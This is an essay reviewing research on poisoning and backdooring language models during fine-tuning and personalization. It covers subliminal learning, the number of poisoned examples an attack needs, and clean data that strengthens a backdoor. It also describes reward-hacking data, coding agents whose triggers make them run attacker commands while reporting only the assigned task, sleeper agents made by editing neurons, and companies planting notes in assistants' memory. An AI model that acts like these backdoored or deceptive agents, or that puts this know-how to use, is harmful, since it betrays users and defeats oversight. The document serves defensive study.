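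Rao and colleagues show how a superficial feature of the data can mislead researchers. Their misaligned model seemed to recover after about 40 examples of good financial advice, and then to resist further training on bad answers. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again. They did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their result casts doubt on claims about how quickly it appears and disappears more than on its existence.

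The origin of the examples may matter most for an honest firm. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on misaligned human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had produced from the same content did cause it. A firm that trains on its own old correspondence may therefore run less risk than one that has a model rewrite it as tidy examples.

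### Traits that the data do not show

In the experiments described so far, a careful reader could see what was odd about the examples. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pick up a trait from data that doesn't visibly contain it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and kept 10,000. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on these lists and asked it for its favourite animal. The student chose cats much more often than before, although its fine-tuning data contained neither the word "cat" nor the teacher's instructions.

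More dangerous traits can be passed on in the same way. According to Askin and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found that student models became misaligned after training on numbers or code generated by a misaligned teacher. Cloud and colleagues got the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning, but only when teacher and student had the same starting point.

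A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Let both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait be a small change $\delta$ to them. For an input $x$, the trait changes the teacher's outputs by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. If the student learns to match these outputs by reducing the squared error, its first update is $\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J \delta$, with a small positive step size $\eta$. The overlap between the student's update and the teacher's change is then

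$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The update can't point away from the teacher, whatever $x$ is about. A student with different starting weights has a different sensitivity matrix, so the overlap can be positive or negative.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition on many versions of Pythia-160M, a very small model. The versions differed in their starting weights or in the order of their original training data. The table gives the share of runs in which the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median increase in those runs.

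| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but without it the effect is usually tiny. Part of the effect apparently arises because the teacher's trait changes which numbers it favours. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the first numbers in its lists. These still produced 40 to 92 percent of the effect in the Pythia models and 5 to 36 percent in a larger family of models.

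Nief and colleagues consider subliminal learning a fragile by-product of LoRA adapters. In their experiments it was strongest with medium-sized adapters and disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the standing instructions. One student model named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the instructions used in training and 12.9 percent with none, compared with 8.9 percent before training. However, Tang and colleagues did get the effect with full fine-tuning, and so did Clarke and colleagues, though in most of their runs it faded as training went on. Even if the effect were confined to adapters, it could still affect customers of a hosted service that trains adapters, as Microsoft's does.

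The amount of data required is a better reason to doubt that subliminal learning works through small files. Clarke and colleagues tried to teach models to answer in German using only number lists. Qwen3-8B never picked up the habit from 5,000 lists, and another small model needed about 50,000. With only a few hundred distinct texts, Tang and colleagues got about 90 percent of the effect they got from 20,000, but in that experiment the teacher model supplied its probabilities for every possible next token. A customer who uploads a file of written answers can't supply those probabilities.

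## Whether clean data weakens poisoned data

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 suggest that when an outsider tampers with a firm's training file, the number of poisoned examples usually matters much more than their share of the file. They also suggest that some kinds of clean data make a backdoor stronger. Researchers have often described attacks in terms of the poisoned share, which implies that the firm's own clean data offers some protection. Ten bad examples would then be dangerous in a file of a hundred but not in a file of a hundred thousand.

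### Counting poisoned examples

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that a small number of poisoned examples might be enough to corrupt a model. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples, mostly of judging whether a text is positive or toxic, and tried to make the models treat any text that mentioned a chosen phrase as positive. With 100 poisoned examples, about 2 percent of the dataset, a model misjudged 92.8 percent of the negative texts that contained the phrase. Those examples had false labels, which a careful reader could spot. When every label was correct, 100 poisoned examples still produced an error rate of 55.6 percent, and 400 produced 77.6 percent. Wan and colleagues didn't vary the amount of clean data, so their results don't establish whether 100 examples would also be enough in a much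 larger dataset.

Souly and colleagues tested whether more clean data weakens an attack. In their main experiment, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 in models of every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion. Anthropic, which took part in the study, calls it unrealistic to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, because even a small percentage of a large model's training data is an implausible amount of text.

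Their fine-tuning tests are closer to personalization. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on files of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, aiming for a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. For every poisoned example, the file had a harmful request without the trigger, answered with a refusal. The rest of each file was ordinary harmless instructions. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples, and the models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

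Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they used OpenAI's hosted service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. At all three file sizes, the attack success rate passed 80 percent once the file contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Those examples made up 5 to 9 percent of the smallest file and less than 0.1 percent of the largest.

A formula that they fitted to the Llama results shows how little the size of the file matters. With $\beta$ poisoned examples in a file of $n$ examples, the attack success rate is roughly

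$$A = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}.$$

This formula predicts that an 80 percent success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a file of 1,000 and about 34 in a file of 100,000. Clean data does weaken the poison here, but the attacker needs only about four more examples when the file is a hundred times as large. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so there is little reason to rely on the exact numbers.

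The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the size of the training steps and the order of the examples. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, larger steps cut the number needed for 80 percent success from 90 to 20. When all the poisoned examples came at the end of the Llama training, 20 were too few and about 100 were enough, and the attack needed fewer after 1,000 clean examples than after 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. When the poisoned examples came first, a long run of clean data removed the backdoor. Clean data therefore seems to protect better when it comes before or after the poisoned data than when the two are mixed, but training files are normally shuffled.

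### Preference data and larger models

The main contrary result comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), which studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people's rankings of answers train a reward model, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The simulated attacker was one of the people ranking answers and wanted a trigger that would make the language model comply with any harmful request. Poisoning 0.5 percent of the rankings, or 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75 to 44 percent. But the backdoor reached the finished language model only when the attacker had poisoned about 5 percent of the data.

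Rando and Tramèr changed the poisoned share within a collection of fixed size, so the share and the number of poisoned rankings rose together. Their results therefore don't show whether clean data dilutes the poison. Five percent of that collection is about 2,100 rankings, and the results fit a minimum of 2,100 as well as they fit a minimum of 5 percent. They attribute the need for so many poisoned rankings mainly to the two stages of training. The attacker can't write the answers, and in the second stage the reward model scores them. Fewer poisoned rankings were enough when training went through the data more times or when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that hosted services sell, has no separate reward model, and whoever writes the training pairs chooses both answers. The 5 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what a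 customer of a hosted service can do with a preference file.

Larger models may need even less poison. In *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that the larger ones were significantly more susceptible to fine-tuning data in which a small fraction was poisoned. Souly and colleagues see this as consistent with their results.

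Other results on model size are more mixed. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, a model with 3 billion weights misjudged texts more than twice as often as one with 770 million. But when they tried to spoil answers on every kind of task, a model with 11 billion weights lost fewer points (25.0) than the one with 770 million (36.9). Rando and Tramèr saw no clear difference between reward models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights.

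A recent study from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic again found larger models more vulnerable, according to the Chinese news report *AI模型越大越容易被投毒* (凤凰网, 2026). The researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the original training text, and a model with 4 billion weights produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the triggered prompts. If all the prompts were equally easy and the attempts independent, a single attempt would succeed about 8 percent of the time.

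### Clean data that makes a backdoor stronger

In these experiments, clean data either weakened the effect of the poisoned data or made little difference. But Clarke and colleagues found cases in which poisoned data barely works unless it is mixed with clean data. They call this homeopathic learning, after the pseudoscientific belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The main experiment used subliminal learning to pass on a trait through lists of numbers. One copy of Qwen3-8B was instructed to answer everything in German, and it continued lists for users with a particular first name, the trigger. A copy without those instructions produced clean lists for users who gave another name or none. A student model trained on 5,000 lists from the German-speaking copy never answered ordinary questions in German. A student trained on those 5,000 lists plus 100,000 clean ones answered in German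 72.0 percent of the time when the user gave the trigger name, and never otherwise.

Adding clean data also lengthens the training, which might have caused the effect. Clarke and colleagues tested this by training a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for as many updates as the largest mixture had received, and the rate stayed at zero. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones gave a rate of at most 4.0 percent. When they removed the names from all the examples in nine versions of the experiment, the German answers disappeared in every version. The student evidently needs some feature that distinguishes the poisoned examples from the clean ones. The rate also rose from zero to 98.7 percent in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model.

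In a file of fixed size, the effect is strongest when clean and poisoned lists are mixed. With 30,000 lists in total, the rate of German answers was zero when all were clean, 58.7 percent when 30 percent were poisoned, and zero when all were poisoned. A second set of runs with newly generated lists reached only 36.7 percent at the same mixture, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

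Subliminal learning is strange, so an effect found only there would be of limited interest. Clarke and colleagues therefore tried three other kinds of data. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the unwanted behaviour.

| Experiment | Poisoned data alone | Mixed with clean data | Mixed, but no trigger in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers, Qwen3-8B | 0 | 72.0 | 0 |
| 19th-century persona, Qwen3-8B | 8.1 | 71.9 | At most 6.1 |
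| 19th-century persona, Gemma 3 4B | At most 8.3 | 77.3 | At most 6.1 |
| Misaligned answers, Qwen3-8B | 6.7 | 15.7 | 4.5 |
| Misread digits, small image classifier | 9.8 | 60.5 | At most 0.3 |

The persona experiment used obsolete bird names, which can make a model write like a 19th-century book. The researchers attached the trigger to 600 requests answered with such names and added up to 20,000 requests answered with names still in use. When they trained Gemma on a file of the same total size, for the same number of updates, but with only 100 poisoned examples, the persona appeared in 7.7 percent of answers. The increase therefore came from combining clean data with enough poison. The rates are probably too high. A human reviewer found a coherent persona in 55.5 percent of 220 answers that the automated judge had counted as 19th-century, and a stricter reviewer found one in 27.5 percent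 of a smaller sample. Many of the remaining answers just contained old-fashioned fragments, although these too appeared only after the trigger.

The experiment on misalignment is the most relevant to safety. Its poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the stated test for a task, a habit called reward hacking, under a standing instruction to do so. The instruction is a defence called inoculation prompting, meant to prevent the habit when the instruction is absent. Every file had 970 examples. A student trained only on poisoned examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time under the instruction, compared with 4.3 percent for the untrained model. When clean examples replaced four-fifths of the poisoned ones, leaving 194, the rate more than doubled to 15.7 percent. The increase is modest. Each rate comes from the point in training where that run was most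 misaligned, but choosing that point raised the rates of students trained only on clean data by only about one percentage point.

Clarke and colleagues took a small image classifier that could already read handwritten digits and trained it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and a false label of 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training on this data alone, the network labelled 83.5 percent of unpatched digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had mostly learned to label those digits as 7, with or without the patch. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4, the digits themselves no longer predicted a 7, but the patch still did. The network then misread 60.5 percent of patched images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, although those digits had never carried the patch in training. Adding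 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered that error rate to 6.2 percent. Every run had the same number of updates, so extra training can't explain the difference.

Adding clean data doesn't make a very small amount of poisoned data effective. With 100,000 clean number lists, 400 poisoned lists had no effect on Qwen3-8B, but the model answered in German 18.0 percent of the time with 500 and 70.0 percent with 1,500. The minimum seems to depend on the proportion of poisoned examples in the data. The effect began when each update included about one poisoned example on average, and with 500 poisoned lists, too much clean data weakened it again.

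### A formula for the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain their results with a simple statistical model. The student has to attribute the trait to something in the poisoned examples. It can attribute an amount $b_{\text{task}}$ to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and an amount $b_{\text{trig}}$ to the trigger. Let $\theta$ be the strength of the trait in the poisoned data. On average, training then minimizes

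$$n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + q\,n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2.$$

In the first term, $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples. They always contain the task and the trigger together, so they determine only the sum of the two amounts. The second term represents $n_c$ clean examples, which contain the task without the trait and so push $b_{\text{task}}$ toward zero. The number $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model. The penalty on the task has the same effect as $a$ extra examples that contain the task but not the trigger or the trait, and the penalty on the trigger has the same effect as $c$ extra examples that contain only the trigger. A name is a minor feature of a prompt, so attributing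 the trait to it takes a larger change to the model than attributing it to the task, and $c$ is therefore much larger than $a$.

At the minimum, the pressures on the two amounts balance:

$$(a + q\,n_c)\,b_{\text{task}} = c\,b_{\text{trig}} = n_p(\theta - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}}).$$

Solving for the fraction of the trait that the student attributes to the trigger, $L = b_{\text{trig}}/\theta$, gives

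$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}.$$

An ordinary question can contain the trigger but not the number task, so $b_{\text{trig}}$ is the only part of the lesson that affects the answer. Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. For 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean data,

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 30} \approx 0.03.$$

The student attributes almost all of the trait to the task, because that is the cheaper explanation. With 100,000 clean examples of the same task,

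$$L = \frac{1}{1 + 0.3 + 0.015} \approx 0.76.$$

The clean data has made the task a very expensive explanation, which leaves the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity $q$ | $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0 | – | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.03 |

$L$ is a fraction of the trait's strength, not a share of answers, so its closeness to the measured 72 percent means little. The general pattern is more informative. More poison alone doesn't help the attack, similar clean data helps a lot, and unrelated data does nothing. $L$ can't exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$ however much clean data there is, so the attack needs a minimum amount of poison.

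Measurements of the students' activations support this account. The researchers measured how far each student's activations had moved from the original model's in the direction produced by an explicit instruction to answer in German. The instruction itself causes a shift of 736 on their scale. In a student trained only on poisoned lists, the shift was 100 for prompts with the trigger name and 51 for prompts with other names, a slight and fairly general move toward German that never appeared in its answers. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 with the trigger name, and the activations for other names moved in an almost unrelated direction.

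The formula doesn't fit all the results. It implies that poisoned data alone should never work, but 50,000 poisoned lists were enough for Gemma without any clean ones. When the clean and poisoned tasks are the same, it predicts the strongest effect from a half-and-half mixture, but the German experiment peaked at 30 or 35 percent poison. It also leaves out the training algorithm, although the German effect disappeared in Gemma when the researchers switched to a simpler one. Clarke and colleagues call the formula a simplified hypothesis, and they didn't test full fine-tuning of larger models.

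### Which clean data protects

Clean data gives the most protection when the poison has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, which made 19 to 25 percent of its answers to general questions misaligned. Adding 30,000 ordinary instructions lowered the rate to between 3.4 and 6.4 percent, about the same as the original model's 4.8 percent. They then added a trigger to the poisoned examples and repeated the training with clean data. The model again looked normal without the trigger, but 49 to 54 percent of its answers were misaligned when the trigger was present, so the clean data had limited where the behaviour appeared without removing it. Subliminal learning without a trigger is also easy to dilute. According to Clarke and colleagues' review, Schrodi and colleagues almost eliminated it by taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased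 model.

Clean examples can also weaken a backdoor if they contain the trigger, since the trigger then no longer predicts the bad behaviour. For example, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* reports that harmless examples carrying the same special instruction as the bad ones could reduce the unwanted trait under that instruction. A firm can't count on this protection, because an attacker who picks a rare trigger can be fairly sure the firm's own data doesn't contain it.

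When the clean data lacks the trigger, its effect depends on how closely it resembles the poison. In the bird experiment, the persona was strongest when the clean examples gave the modern names of the same birds, and it almost never appeared when they were general instructions instead. The pattern was less clear in the reward-hacking experiment, where one collection of general instructions raised misalignment to 9.7 percent, from 6.7 percent with poison alone, but mathematics problems did not raise it.

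This may also explain why Souly and colleagues saw clean data make so little difference. For each poisoned example, their files always included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, so the model already had the contrast that teaches it to rely on the trigger. They increased the harmless instruction data a hundredfold, but this data bears little resemblance to a harmful request, so in the formula it is close to adding examples with $q = 0$. The two studies are therefore compatible, though nobody has repeated the Llama experiment while varying the number of refusals separately.

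Clean data can strengthen a backdoor for a different reason if training rewards the planted behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned examples to teach two models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, to consult an outside tool that an attacker controlled. After this first stage, the attack worked at most 0.2 percent of the time, so a test at that point would have found almost nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning on unaltered data then raised the rate to between 40 and 98 percent on tasks like those in training, and to between 13 and 30 percent on others. The rate rose because the tool gave correct answers, which earned the model a higher reward.

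### Files of ten to a few hundred examples

None of these experiments used a file as small as those in few-example personalization, so applying their results to such files is partly guesswork. The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs is a bigger obstacle in a small file, where they make up a larger share. The 50 to 90 examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo needed would be at least half of a file of 100. Extending the Llama formula down to 100 examples, well below the range that Souly and colleagues tested, gives about 28. By either estimate, an outsider who can place two examples in a file of 100 has far too few for a backdoor, and a customer who reads the file has a good chance of noticing 28 strange examples. An attacker who writes the whole file doesn't face this obstacle.

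But small files often go through training many times, while Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests used each example once. Repetition can substitute well for new examples. In the German experiment, ten passes over 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists had about the same effect as one pass over ten times as many. Wan and colleagues' attack succeeded 21.4 percent of the time after two passes and 92.8 percent after ten. If repetition works equally well for the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted, five to nine poisoned examples seen ten times could have the same effect as 50 to 90 seen once. That would make it feasible for an outsider to poison a file of a hundred examples. Testing this would be simple, and more useful for personalization than another test with 100,000 examples.

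There is less reason to worry that a small clean file will strengthen the poison. The smallest number of poisoned examples with which Clarke and colleagues found a strong effect in a language model was 100, in a file of 5,000 bird names. With their illustrative constants, ten poisoned examples could never raise $L$ above 0.007, though a trigger more conspicuous than a first name would have a smaller $c$ and a higher limit.

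The clean data in a personal file is the kind that would help a backdoor most. The examples tend to be alike, such as emails by one person or answers in one format, so a disguised poisoned example differs from the clean ones mainly in its trigger. Clean data should protect better against scattered mistakes, such as a few pieces of bad advice that share no feature that could serve as a trigger.

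## Who can plant the examples and who is harmed

Even if an attack needs only a handful of poisoned examples, an outsider still has to get them into somebody's training file. Poisoned examples can get in by five routes, and a malicious customer's own upload is only one of them. Even that route can hurt other people, although sceptics argue that it damages only a private copy of the model. Their argument doesn't address the other four routes.

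| Route | Who chooses the bad material | What changes | Who meets the result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own upload | The customer | The customer's copy | The customer's targets, or the users of its product | Experiments on commercial models |
| Public dataset | Whoever publishes or edits it | Every model trained on it | The users of all those models | Experiments |
| Shared model or adapter | Its publisher | Nothing further, since it arrives already altered | Whoever downloads it, and their users | Experiments, plus real malware in model packages |
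| Ratings and conversations | Ordinary users | The model of the firm that collects them | All of that firm's users | Experiments |
| Stored memory | Anyone whose text or link reaches the assistant | Saved notes, but no weights | Usually one user | Recorded attempts by 31 companies |

### The customer's own upload

A customer who removes a hosted model's refusals can harm other people even if the customer keeps the modified copy private. For example, the customer could use it to write fraudulent emails that cause people to lose money. The experiments on OpenAI's models can't show how many customers have made such copies.

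Many people may also use the private copy, because firms buy fine-tuning to build products. If a firm offers its adapted model through a chat window, everyone who uses it is exposed to the effects of the training, even if the firm is honest and weakened the refusals by accident. A dishonest firm might want a backdoor, because business clients may test a product before they buy it, and a backdoor would let the product behave well during the tests.

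When the customer is a firm, the manager who orders the training may leave the examples to an employee or a contractor. That person can deceive the firm as an outsider could, but may control the whole file of examples.

### Datasets that strangers publish

An attacker who poisons a public dataset can reach many firms without breaking into any of them. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe this danger for coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. They warn that poisoned datasets, like poisoned models, can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine.

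The harm can also come from plain falsehoods. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI, cites a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers replaced 0.001 percent of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. The task is harder than the percentage suggests. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, 0.001 percent would be a million tokens, or about a thousand articles of a thousand tokens each. An attacker could generate that much text with a language model in an afternoon, but would still have to get it into the collection.

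Poisoning a public dataset is a narrower route into few-example personalization, because a file of seven emails by one person contains nothing from such a dataset. The danger grows when a firm has too few examples of its own and adds a collection from the internet, or has a contractor do so. The attacker has little control over which firms use the data, so a public dataset suits indiscriminate harm better than an attack on one company.

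### Models and adapters that arrive already altered

Anyone can publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, on a public site, and people who download one usually know little about the examples it was trained on. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) reported how far an attacker could exploit this with coding agents. The researchers, from Northeastern University and Microsoft, planted backdoors in two open-weight models and ran the models in three harnesses. Three of the researchers also worked on *Trained to betray*. A harness, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, is the program that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands.

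The researchers tested attacks on the confidentiality of the user's information, the integrity of the system and its availability. When the agent read material containing the trigger while working, the model issued the attacker's command and the harness executed it, often with all the user's permissions. The attack succeeded up to 96.2 percent of the time. An attacker could make the backdoor work across harnesses or limit it to one. The agent could also finish its assigned task and mention only that task in its closing message.

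That success rate assumes that the trigger is present, so it isn't the share of users who would be harmed. Suppose 10,000 programmers adopted such a model and one in a hundred of them met the trigger once. At 96.2 percent, about 96 machines would be compromised. Nobody knows realistic figures for how many programmers would adopt the model or what share would meet the trigger. After publishing the model, the attacker can't control either number, or choose who downloads it or which harness those users run.

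Good performance doesn't show that a checkpoint is safe. Some of the poisoned models beat the clean one on standard benchmarks, which gives people a reason to adopt them. Poor performance wouldn't be strong evidence of a backdoor either, since Syros and colleagues cite recent work in which fine-tuning small coding models on clean data lowered their scores on agent tasks by about five points. Their own first attempts at a backdoor also made the models worse at programming, and they needed another stage of training to undo the loss. They conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chat models, but expect it to get easier. There is no established way to certify that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

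An attacker may not need training data at all. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that researchers gave a capable agent model a dormant backdoor, making it a "sleeper agent", by editing fewer than ten neurons. A buyer who inspected every training example would find nothing wrong. Microsoft also found that frontier agents could detect the unusual edits. This contradicts the claim in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a study of agents that leak data, that a conditional behaviour stored in the weights looks like any other ability until the right context appears. However, a few edited neurons may be easier to spot than the effects of fine-tuning, which spreads its changes over many more weights. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft had not yet seen anyone use the technique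 outside research.

The most dependable protection for now is probably to limit what an agent can do. In the attack that Syros and colleagues describe, the agent's permissions limit the damage, so a programmer who runs an unfamiliar model in an isolated environment, without passwords or access to important files, has much less to lose. Such limits work even against undetected backdoors, but they also make the agent less useful, so many people won't use them.

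A firm that downloads a poisoned model and personalizes it will probably pass the backdoor on. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes tests in which a backdoor in a base model survived extensive fine-tuning on clean data. A few clean examples are even less likely to remove it. Training corrects the errors a model makes on those examples, and the backdoor causes no errors if its trigger never appears in them. Customers of the large hosted services are better protected, since they normally start from a model on the provider's own list.

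Adapters spread in the same way and are easier to share because they are small. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Liu and colleagues showed in 2024 that backdoored LoRA adapters could spread as people merged them with others and uploaded the results. Someone who downloads a merged adapter may not know that it includes the original attacker's work.

The people who wrote the training examples can be victims too. *Model-as-a-Trojan* also cites work by Feng and Tramèr, who showed that an attacker can corrupt a base model so that it later reveals the data a customer trains it on. Wang and Luan note in their survey that poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. Personalization files often consist of somebody's emails, so these privacy attacks could matter more to an ordinary firm than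 a model that will discuss weapons.

Criminals already use public model sites, though the recorded cases involve ordinary malware. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer documented a package on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that had reached first place among trending models. According to Vectra AI, its loader ran a program that steals information. In 2024 JFrog, another security company, found model files on public sites that ran hostile code when opened. Scanners and safer file formats help protect against code that runs when a model loads, but they don't test what the model has learned. These cases are good evidence that an attacker can get many people to download a bad model, but poor evidence that learned backdoors are in circulation.

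### An early case with image generators

Attackers can take much the same route with image generators. People personalize these models with a few pictures of, say, their dog, so that the model can draw that dog in new scenes. In *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023) used the same procedure to make a model associate a phrase with the wrong subject. This took only a few images, sometimes one, and minutes of training. An earlier backdoor method needed hundreds of text-image pairs and much longer training, and could only make the model produce a general category, such as any person, rather than a particular person, as the new attack could.

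Personalization methods that teach the model a new word gave a reliable backdoor that had no effect when the word was absent. Methods that reuse words the model has already learned were less successful because the new meaning conflicted with the old one, and the model sometimes produced the ordinary picture.

Huang and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the whole training process and publishes the model on an open platform. The victims are people who download it and unexpectedly get political or sexual images. The coding-agent research three years later uses nearly the same scenario, except that the model issues commands instead of producing images. This is much more serious because a command takes effect even if nobody is watching, while an unwanted image does harm when someone looks at it.

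### Ratings and conversations

If a firm trains its model on what users write or which answers they like, the users choose some of the examples. This could be the strongest objection to the private-copy argument, because the firm's main model changes and every user is affected. The attacker in Rando and Tramèr's experiment needed 5 percent of the rankings, which would be a very large number for a provider with millions of users. A small firm with a few hundred rankings would be easier to influence.

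How the firm selects its examples matters as much as how many it has. Suppose an attacker wrote 100 of the firm's 10,000 logged conversations, and the firm picks 200 of the 10,000 for training. If it picks at random, the training set will contain two of the attacker's conversations on average. If it picks the ones that users rated highest, the attacker can rate all 100 of their own conversations highly, and many more may get in. The firm can avoid this with little loss by picking examples at random or limiting how many can come from one account.

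With agents, an attacker can plant bad examples without touching the ratings or the dataset. To save money, developers let a strong model carry out tasks on websites and then train a cheaper model on the records. ServiceNow describes an attacker who plants instructions in the places that the strong model visits. The model follows them but still completes its task, so the obvious filter, checking whether each task succeeded, would not remove the record, and the developer trains on it. ServiceNow tested its attacks on an agent that uses software tools and another that browses the web.

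### Stored memory

Many assistants now save notes about a user, such as preferred formats or current projects, and consult them in later conversations. A false note works much like an example pasted into every future prompt, and it can change the assistant's answers for months without any change to the model's weights. Memory is personalization in the everyday sense, and the clearest evidence of real attack attempts involves memory.

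In early 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant favourable notes about themselves in other people's assistants. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants from 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, written to make an assistant remember a company as a trusted source or recommend its products. The companies hid most of these prompts behind buttons that offered to summarize a web page. All 31 were real businesses, including some in health or finance and one that sold security services. Free software for making the buttons was marketed as a way to get cited by AI.

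Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many assistants saved the notes or how many people got worse advice as a result. It found the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The intent was commercial, and a slightly biased recommendation for accounting software does much less harm than a stolen password. Still, the attackers were ordinary marketing departments, which suggests that people will routinely poison assistants once it is easy and probably legal.

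Bad notes are simpler to fix than a poisoned model because a user can read and delete them. Microsoft recommends doing this from time to time, checking where a link leads before clicking it, and being suspicious of prompts from strangers. It tells security teams to search their email and chat systems for links that carry such instructions. Microsoft also filters known attack patterns and tries to separate a user's instructions from text the assistant has only read.

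Deleting an agent's notes helps less when the agent has rewritten its own software based on what it read. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested coding agents that improve their own tools after attempting public benchmark tasks. For two kinds of security flaw, poisoned tasks led agents based on both gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B to build the flaw into a tool that they would use again. The attack sometimes failed, and in one case the agent proposed a safe version of the tool. In two other combinations of model and flaw, the model often wrote insecure code even on clean tasks, so an attacker would not have needed to poison them.

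*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats models, adapters, memory entries and skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load) as places where the same kind of compromise can lie dormant. This is a sensible way for a firm to view its own system, because a user can't tell from a bad answer which component caused it. The components differ greatly, though, in how hard they are to clean.

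### Whether open-weight models make hosted attacks redundant

A person with some technical skill who wants an assistant without refusals gains little by removing the refusals of a hosted GPT-4.1. Syros and colleagues note that open-weight models have become competitive on benchmarks for agents and tool use, and people can run capable ones on their own machines.

This could change if a provider opened fine-tuning of a model much more capable than the best open-weight ones. Microsoft's private preview for GPT-5 is a step in that direction. The convenience of hosted services could also change this, because customers need no hardware of their own and much less expertise. That probably matters to unskilled attackers, though they are also the ones a provider's checks are most likely to catch.

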